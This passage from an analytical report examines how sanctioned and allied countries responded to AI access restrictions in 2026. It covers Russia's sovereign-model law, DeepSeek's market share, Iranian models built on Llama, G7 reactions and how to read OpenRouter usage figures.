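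### What Russian law favours

Russia's AI law, which President Putin signed in July 2026, creates two classes of favoured model. A "sovereign" model may contain only domestic components, while a "national" model may include open foreign components (Гончарук, 2026, *Путин подписал рамочный закон о регулировании ИИ*). Both must comply with Russian law and "traditional spiritual and moral values".

In June, unnamed sources said that Sberbank's model met the sovereign standard and Yandex's met the national one (Antipov, 2026, *Под суверенную модель подходит «Сбер», под национальную — «Яндекс»*). Yandex's from-scratch model could help it meet the stricter sovereign standard, but the company must have begun work on it before the law was signed.

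Both classes get priority for state support. The government plans to use them first in important parts of its critical infrastructure, according to Российская газета's *Григоренко* (2026), and both must store and process data in Russia. The government can also decide when organisations must use one of them. Ministers planned for most of the law to take effect in March 2027, so existing models can't be a result of it.

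A much stricter earlier draft would have required that only Russian citizens build these models and that they train them only on Russian data. The state oil company Rosneft and other large firms objected. Antipov reports that they warned the rules would raise the cost of adopting AI by 20 to 40 per cent and make new products take twice as long to launch. They argued that all Russian AI used foreign components or data, and that too little Russian text was freely available.

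The government then dropped those requirements. It also abandoned the idea of banning foreign models and decided not to force domestic ones on businesses, according to CNews' *Российские власти передумали запрещать иностранные нейросети* (2026). CNews reported this ten days after Washington's order against Anthropic. Russia was already excluded from Anthropic's models, so the order gave it little new reason to fear foreign AI. Russian companies' complaints about costs seem to have mattered more.

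The law therefore gives Russian developers protected customers without requiring everyone else to switch. It resembles the policy that spread Mir cards, but Russians had little alternative to Mir once Visa and Mastercard left. A Russian business can still choose a Chinese model over GigaChat.

### Who uses DeepSeek

The best cross-country figures come from Microsoft. ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026) gives its estimates for China and the sanctioned states, and the Financial Times' *Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west* adds Ethiopia and Zimbabwe:

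| Country | DeepSeek's estimated market share | Broad American sanctions in 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| China | 89% | No |
| Belarus | 56% | Extensive but not a full embargo |
| Cuba | 49% | Yes |
| Russia | 43% | Extensive but not a full embargo |
| Iran | 25% | Yes |
| Syria | 23% | Mostly lifted at mid-year |
| Ethiopia | 18% | No |
| Zimbabwe | 17% | No |

Most of these people probably use DeepSeek's free chatbot, a hosted Chinese service, since few people can run such a large model on their own computers. A Russian student who switches to DeepSeek because OpenAI excludes Russia now depends on a company that answers to Beijing.

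Microsoft estimates how many people aged 15 to 64 have used a generative AI product in a given period. According to its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), it uses anonymised data from its own products and adjusts for each country's mix of devices and operating systems, internet access and population. Microsoft cautions that no single measure is perfect.

The method has particular weaknesses in sanctioned states. Microsoft stopped new sales in Russia in 2022, so its remaining users there may not be typical. In other sanctioned states, many people reach the internet mainly by phone, where Microsoft has less data of its own. The method might also miss Russians who reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), or count them in the wrong place, because a VPN makes a connection appear to come from another country. It might also miss a bank that runs downloaded model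 weights on its own servers.

The remaining 57 per cent of the Russian market therefore does not show what share of Russians still use American AI. It could include ChatGPT reached through a VPN, as well as other Chinese apps and the Russian services Yandex and GigaChat, if Microsoft's data capture them.

The main version of GigaChat 3.5 Ultra had 1,308 downloads in one month on Hugging Face, but download counts don't measure use, since one download could serve a whole bank and another could be an engineer's brief test. Sberbank is under American sanctions but still distributes its models through Hugging Face, an American site, which shows that the technological break has been incomplete.

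### Did exclusion cause the switch?

A high share for DeepSeek doesn't prove that people switched to it. Suppose 100 people in a country use AI, 80 through American services and 20 through DeepSeek. American companies then block the country, and 60 of their users stop using AI while the other 20 get round the block. DeepSeek's share rises from 20 to 50 per cent, though it still has 20 users.

Something like this may have happened in Belarus and Cuba, where ClickOrlando reports that overall AI use is low. Exclusion may not be the reason, since poor internet access and low incomes could also keep usage down.

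Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* (2026) attributes DeepSeek's spread to its free chatbot and open licence, and in Africa to promotion and partnerships with companies such as Huawei. DeepSeek is also often most common where it is the default chatbot on widely available Chinese phones. These explanations fit Ethiopia and Zimbabwe, where DeepSeek has done well even though neither country is under broad sanctions.

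Comparing Russia with Kazakhstan helps to separate the explanations. Many Kazakhs speak Russian, both countries have large markets for Chinese phones, and DeepSeek's chatbot is free in both. But OpenAI lists Kazakhstan as a supported country, and not Russia or Belarus. Kazakhstan isn't among the ten countries with the highest DeepSeek shares, so its share should be no higher than Zimbabwe's 17 per cent. Russia's share is at least 26 percentage points higher than Kazakhstan's, and Belarus's is at least 39 points higher.

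Price and language can't easily account for a difference that large. Exclusion probably explains much of it, although Russia and Belarus differ from Kazakhstan in other ways, including payment sanctions and their own restrictions on the internet. Phones also complicate the comparison, because Apple and Samsung stopped official sales in Russia in 2022, which helped Chinese brands grow there. If some of those phones came with DeepSeek, that would be an indirect effect of the sanctions.

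The same test gives a weaker result for Iran and Syria. Iran's share is only seven points above Ethiopia's, and Syria's is five points above. Turkmenistan, which censors the internet heavily but doesn't face comparable American sanctions, ranks just below Syria. Iran has faced much tighter sanctions than Russia for much longer, so its share should be higher if exclusion alone explained DeepSeek use. Iranians have long used VPNs to get around their own government's filters, and many can reach ChatGPT the same way, which would give them less reason to switch.

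China had the highest share for a different reason. DeepSeek is a domestic product there, and both American companies and Chinese regulators keep American chatbots out. Chinese use is therefore weak evidence of what a country does when it loses access to a foreign service that its government wanted to keep.

The timing suggests that a good substitute matters as much as exclusion. OpenAI left Russia off its list of supported countries from the start, but DeepSeek only became widely known in January 2025. For the two years in between, Russians who wanted a strong foreign chatbot had more reason to evade the block than to settle for a worse one. Many used DeepSeek once it gave them a free alternative.

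Domestic models are harder to attribute to exclusion because Russia started building them before it was excluded. It adopted a national AI strategy in 2019. Sberbank released a Russian version of GPT-3 in 2020, and Yandex published a model with 100 billion parameters in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release. Both companies also had commercial reasons to serve Russian speakers better than foreign developers did. The AI restrictions didn't start these projects, but they probably protected the companies' home market and gave the government another reason to support them.

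### Iran: working models and a promised platform

Iranian developers have mostly adapted foreign open-weight models. In early 2024, researchers at the University of Tehran built PersianMind on Meta's Llama 2. They added 10,000 Persian tokens to its vocabulary and trained it on nearly two billion tokens of Persian text, about one ten-thousandth of the amount planned for GigaChat 4. The Iranian technology company Part built its Dorna model on Llama 3. Iranian developers were therefore using an American company's open weights before DeepSeek became famous.

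These models show that a university or company in a heavily sanctioned country can turn published weights into a working Persian model for very little money, but neither is evidence of widespread use. Both started from small versions of Llama, so they were never close substitutes for the frontier models of their time.

The Iranian government's plans are more ambitious. In March 2025 officials presented a prototype of a national AI platform. They said it was based on open-source technology and would run inside Iran without foreign APIs, so it would keep working if the country lost international internet access. It's unclear whether the platform's models use foreign weights, since "open-source" can refer to the software around a model. The platform is at most preparation for migration, because a prototype is not yet a working public service.

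Iran had a practical reason to want such a platform, because its own government sometimes cuts the country off from the global internet. It shut down nearly all international access for several days during the war with Israel in June 2025, and again during mass protests in January 2026. During a shutdown, Iranians can't reach ChatGPT or DeepSeek, whatever either company's policy is, and VPNs are little help without an outside connection. A model on a server in Tehran can still be used over the domestic network.

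Internet shutdowns encourage self-hosting more than sanctions do, because Iranians under sanctions can still use DeepSeek when they are online. Shutdowns also make it hard for developers to download new weights or software.

The war that began on 28 February 2026 added dangers for Iran that AI restrictions don't create, such as power cuts and damage to data centres. Microsoft's figure of 25 per cent for DeepSeek's share in Iran predates the war, so it isn't a reliable guide to the period since. If that share has changed, the war is at least as likely a cause as anything American AI companies did.

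### Spies, hackers and armies

Civilian usage figures say almost nothing about intelligence services and armed forces. Most of the documented cases involve hacking and fraud, and three of them illustrate different ways of getting access:

- **North Korea.** Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers had used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American technology companies. Some could not otherwise write basic code or communicate professionally in English. Anthropic closed their accounts.
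- **Iran.** In October 2024 OpenAI described how CyberAv3ngers, a hacking group believed to have links to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, had asked ChatGPT about industrial control equipment, including default passwords. OpenAI judged that the answers gave the group little that it couldn't have found without AI.
- **Russia.** In July 2025 Ukraine's cyber-emergency team, CERT-UA, found malware that asked a Qwen model for commands to run on victims' computers. It attributed the malware, with moderate confidence, to a group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence.

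The first two are forms of evasion. North Korea's government keeps nearly all its people off the global internet, so a few well-connected operatives matter far more there than national usage figures. Their specific aim was to pass as competent employees of American companies.

The Russian case is harder to classify. The model was Chinese and its weights were public, but the malware used a copy through Hugging Face's hosted service, so an American company could have cut off the requests.

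These cases probably make evasion look more common than self-hosting, because OpenAI and Anthropic can catch and publicise misuse only on their own platforms. The three cases show that evasion happens, but not how sanctioned states divide their work between American models and open ones.

In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding an Nvidia Jetson computer in a Russian V2U attack drone, which uses AI to help find targets. The computer is physical evidence of an American chip in a Russian weapon, but a small vision system like this doesn't need a frontier language model. The makers of Iran's Abu Mahdi cruise missile claim that it uses AI to plan its route. Even if that is true, it wouldn't show that Iran has replaced the models that American companies deny it.

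### Migration, evasion and speed

Many ordinary users in Russia have switched, mostly to a foreign hosted service, while Russian banks and technology companies have built models for domestic customers. Evasion has also continued, and is better documented for state-backed groups than for the public. In Iran, DeepSeek's modest share and the long-standing use of VPNs suggest that evasion plays a larger part than in Russia, but there is too little evidence to say whether evasion or switching is more common.

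The move to DeepSeek was much faster than the move to SPFS, Russia's alternative payment network. Microsoft published its 43 per cent estimate of DeepSeek's market share a year after the chatbot became popular. SPFS took six years from the start of work to carry about a fifth of Russia's domestic payment messages. The two shares measure different things, but we would expect chatbot users to move faster because they can switch without anyone else joining.

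The speed also owes a lot to work that China had already done. Russia built SPFS itself, but it got DeepSeek finished and free. T-Bank started with weights that Alibaba had spent a great deal to train. Models that Russia built itself are a fairer comparison with SPFS, and they show little speed advantage. SPFS was fully working after about three years, while Sberbank took just over three and a half years from launching GigaChat to releasing a model that, by its own tests, rivals good Chinese models at some tasks.

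Unlike SPFS, GigaChat 4 will soon need a successor, and each new model will take more chips if Sberbank's competitors keep using more. Chip controls haven't stopped Russia from building a useful model, but if Frolov is right, they have helped keep it about a year behind the best American ones.

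## How countries that were not targets responded

A country that neither imposes a control nor is its target can weaken it by supplying the target, as China has supplied Russia with goods and AI models, or by leaving the restricted service itself. Each customer that leaves reduces the number that later controls can reach, and may give a substitute service more money to improve. SWIFT bans have lasted partly because banks outside Iran and Russia mostly stayed on SWIFT.

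The American order of June 2026 cut off allies as well as rivals, but Fable 5 came back after 19 days.

### Allies first asked for more access

G7 leaders met in France three days after the order. French president Emmanuel Macron warned that nobody would buy American AI if they feared losing it at any moment, as Stargardter reported in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. According to Newsday (2026), he also called the order "strictly nationalist" and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down.

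But Macron used the warning to argue that Washington should share its models more widely. The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let chosen countries or companies use restricted American models for cyber-defence. Ursula von der Leyen, whose Commission had just proposed laws to reduce Europe's reliance on American technology, told the same summit that both sides would gain if the EU used the best models.

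Some Japanese institutions had been using Mythos, and Japan initially responded to the order by suggesting that it might turn to OpenAI for help with its cyber-defences, according to Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*. Switching would have given Japan little protection, because Washington soon had OpenAI limit access to its newest model too.

The allies may get some of what they asked for. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic said, after the controls ended, that it was working with the government to extend Mythos to international partners. Countries that lobby for a place on the approved list still expect to depend on the American service.

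### Old projects, new slogans

Work on GLM-5.2, Fugu Ultra from the Japanese company Sakana AI, and an open model from the city of Rio de Janeiro began before the order, although Graylin and Rosenwasser present the releases as responses to it. The companies did respond to the order in their marketing.

Z.ai opened GLM-5.2 to paying subscribers on 13 June and published the weights on 16 June (Willison, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, 2026). The weights came out four days after the order, not the next day as Graylin and Rosenwasser write. GMT8 Press' *After the ban of the strongest Anthropic model* (2026) gives the launch time as 17:21. Anthropic had received Washington's letter at the same clock time, 17:21, so Z.ai probably chose the time as a joke. But the company must have trained the model before the order.

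Sakana launched Fugu Ultra on 22 June, promising "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", though Noqta (2026) dates the start of its public testing to 25 April, seven weeks before the order. The promise is doubtful because Fugu relies on other companies' models. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* describes a model that divides up a task and passes the parts to these models, which include American ones such as Claude Opus 4.8, according to Pokee AI's *Sakana AI Ships Fugu, an Orchestration Model*. Fugu could use another model if one company withdrew its own, but if Washington restricted all the leading American models, Fugu would lose much of its capability, at least until Sakana added the open models it was planning to include.

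Rio de Janeiro had been adapting Alibaba's Qwen for months. The city created a Qwen-based model on Hugging Face in January (PromptLayer, *Rio-3.0-Open*) and presented a family of six models on 2 April (Rio de Janeiro City Hall, 2026). PromptLayer lists 148,000 downloads but only five likes for the January model, so automated systems may account for many of the downloads.

Government responses were also a mixture of old and new:

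| Response | Under way before 12 June? | How firm it was |
|---|---|---|
| EU package for chips, cloud and AI | Yes, proposed on 3 June | Draft laws, with financing unsettled |
| South Korea's contest to develop Korean-language models | Yes | State-backed programme |
| More French public money for AI | Macron's promise came after the order | A promise |
| French domestic intelligence replacing Palantir's software | Unclear | Announced decision |
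| Britain's "fully sovereign" frontier model | Unclear | Plan by a group of companies |
| "Trusted partners" scheme | No | Under discussion |

The French intelligence service's decision is the most concrete of these, but the order didn't cover Palantir, an American data-analysis company. The Innovator quotes the prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, as saying that France "cannot accept new strategic dependencies in the digital sphere". Replacing an intelligence system takes a long time to prepare, so the order may have affected the announcement more than the decision.

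The EU package supports the idea that allies react to the mere possibility of a cut-off, although it can't have been a response to the order. GMF's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* explains that Brussels was already worried that the White House might end access to critical services. The package aims for €422 billion of investment over ten years and to triple data-centre capacity within five to seven. Its purchasing rules are much weaker. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, under the proposal, only about 10 per cent of cloud contracts would carry a strong European sovereignty standard, and any supplier could compete for the rest.

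By 1 July, 46 countries were putting public money into some 135 sovereign AI projects, according to *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026). The order was then less than three weeks old, and governments can't plan and fund many projects that quickly, so nearly all of these must have begun before it.

### What the 61 per cent figure measures

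Graylin and Rosenwasser cite the model marketplace OpenRouter as evidence that users are moving to China. They write that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 per cent of its traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61 per cent of use "among the top models" in 2026. Those two percentages are shares of different totals. ORF Middle East, a think tank, gives shares of all traffic for both dates, and Traders Union gives a comparison for the 20 most-used models:

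| Date | Chinese models' use | Measured against |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Under 2% | All OpenRouter traffic |
| April 2026 | Over 45% | All OpenRouter traffic |
| Early June 2026 | Twice the American total | The top 20 models |
| 2026 | About 61% | "The top models" |

Counting only the top models can make the Chinese share much larger. For example, if the top models handled 60 of every 100 tokens, and Chinese models handled 37 of those 60 and 8 of the other 40, the Chinese share would be about 62 per cent among the top models but 45 per cent of all traffic. Growth after April may also explain some of the gap between the real figures.

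The rise was enormous on either measure, and most of it came before the order. Chinese companies made the four most-used models on OpenRouter in the week of the order.

OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who want to reach many models through one account, so they switch models more readily than most users. Its figures exclude businesses, such as banks, that buy Claude directly from Anthropic, as well as people who use DeepSeek's own app or run Chinese models on their own machines. Chinese models' share of use on OpenRouter could therefore be higher or lower than their share worldwide.

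Token shares are also a poor measure of revenue. In June, a million tokens of output cost $3.48 from DeepSeek V4 Pro and $50 from Fable 5. If Chinese models produced 61 of every 100 tokens at the first price and American models produced 39 at the second, the Chinese models would earn about 10 per cent of the revenue. Most American models cost less than Fable 5, and at a hypothetical average of $15 the Chinese share would be 27 per cent. Some use of Chinese models earned no revenue, because the two models that led OpenRouter's coding rankings in the spring were free in some programming tools.

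The best test of the order's effect would be to compare American companies' foreign revenue before June with their foreign revenue after access returned on 1 July, but RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that the companies don't publish data on their customers worldwide. The closest substitute is Taboga's estimate that the leading American developers' traffic on OpenRouter nearly tripled between January and July, even as their share fell. American services were therefore still growing on the platform where Chinese competition was strongest, though we can't tell from these figures whether they would have grown faster without the order. Chinese companies grew too. Sharma reports that Moonshot's revenue from its paid API tripled after it released Kimi K3.

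### National models built on Chinese weights

Singapore's national AI programme and K2-Think, a model from the United Arab Emirates, both build on Qwen. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite both as evidence that countries are looking for alternatives to American AI. But both countries chose Qwen in 2025, so the June order can't explain those choices.

Singapore can adapt Qwen, a Chinese model, and still use American ones. The United Arab Emirates, which accepted American conditions to get chips, can also combine suppliers. An Emirati ministry could run a model of Chinese origin on hardware that needed Washington's approval.

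In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure, as Sharma recounts. This is only one case, but it suggests that Washington could tolerate a third country's use of Chinese model weights more easily than its use of Chinese chips. Buying Huawei chips helps fund the industry that American controls are meant to hold back, whereas weights can be copied for free.

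A country with a national model still depends on American companies if the model runs on their clouds. Many African sovereign-AI projects depend on American clouds and grants.

### Could middle powers build a model together?

Several people responded to the order by proposing that countries other than the United States and China pool their resources. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, suggested that the EU share computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, told the G7 that democracies should also produce "the second most capable AI". Cohere would benefit from such a policy, but his argument doesn't depend on that.

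The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) makes the most detailed proposals. The council, which advises the French government, wants European states to set aside part of their public supercomputers for coordinated frontier research. It also wants public buyers to favour European suppliers, because anyone building a new model needs customers as well as chips. It sees a chance to recruit foreign engineers at American AI companies, some of whom had just lost access to their own employers' models.

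Cost alone wouldn't rule out a joint project to train a frontier model. A frontier training cluster costs three to five billion dollars, while the EU package aims for investment averaging about €42 billion a year across chips, data centres and software. If each member of the project received a copy of the finished weights, no member could later take the model away from another.

The harder problems are speed and commitment. The members would have to agree on where to put the cluster and who could use it, then keep paying for larger ones as frontier models advanced. Europe has a poor record on both, as the slow start of Galileo and the underfunding of INSTEX showed. The cluster would probably also need American chips, so the US government could still slow the project.

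Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, doubts that matching frontier models is worth the cost if the performance gap is only a few percentage points, and prefers smaller models that need less electricity. That makes more sense for routine office work than for cyber-defence.

ORF Middle East recommends a cheaper policy of arranging contracts and software so that a country can change models when it needs to. This wouldn't give any country its own frontier model, but it would reduce the damage from a sudden cut-off, and a government could start with its next contract.

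### The price of hedging

Switching to local AI services can raise costs by 10 to 30 per cent, according to a McKinsey estimate cited in The Daily Star's *Anthropic becomes a cautionary sovereign-AI fable*. At that rate, a government that moved a tenth of its AI spending to a local supplier as a backup would increase its total bill by only 1 to 3 per cent. Moving everything would add the full 10 to 30 per cent and might mean accepting a worse model, so a small backup is easier to justify than a full departure.

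Chinese models are cheaper, but they carry a political risk. Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, is already on an American blacklist, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*. Sharma reported in September that the US government was considering adding Moonshot to the Entity List, its export blacklist, and making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table".

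These measures would affect users differently. The Entity List restricts what others may supply to a company, so it would pose little risk to a Brazilian city that downloads free weights and runs them on its own machines. A city that ran the same model on an American cloud could lose its host. A bank that paid Moonshot for hosted access could face the most risk if the Treasury imposed sanctions, because its dollar accounts would also be at stake. More than 230 companies and organisations, as well as Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, have warned Washington against broad restrictions on open models, so it may never adopt the toughest measures.

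The supply of Chinese weights may also shrink. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) expects China's most powerful models won't stay freely downloadable.

An earlier breach of trust suggests how long the reaction to the June order might last. In 2013 Edward Snowden leaked documents about American surveillance. The German chancellor called for a "European internet", and customers looked for European data centres. Kerry, who was acting US commerce secretary at the time, stresses that the distrust endured, and that the EU's highest court has since struck down two agreements on sending data to the United States. Yet in 2026 the EU still relied on foreign suppliers for about 70 per cent of its cloud computing. American AI companies may have more trouble keeping customers than cloud companies do, since sending a hospital's questions to a different model is much easier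 than moving its records out of a cloud.
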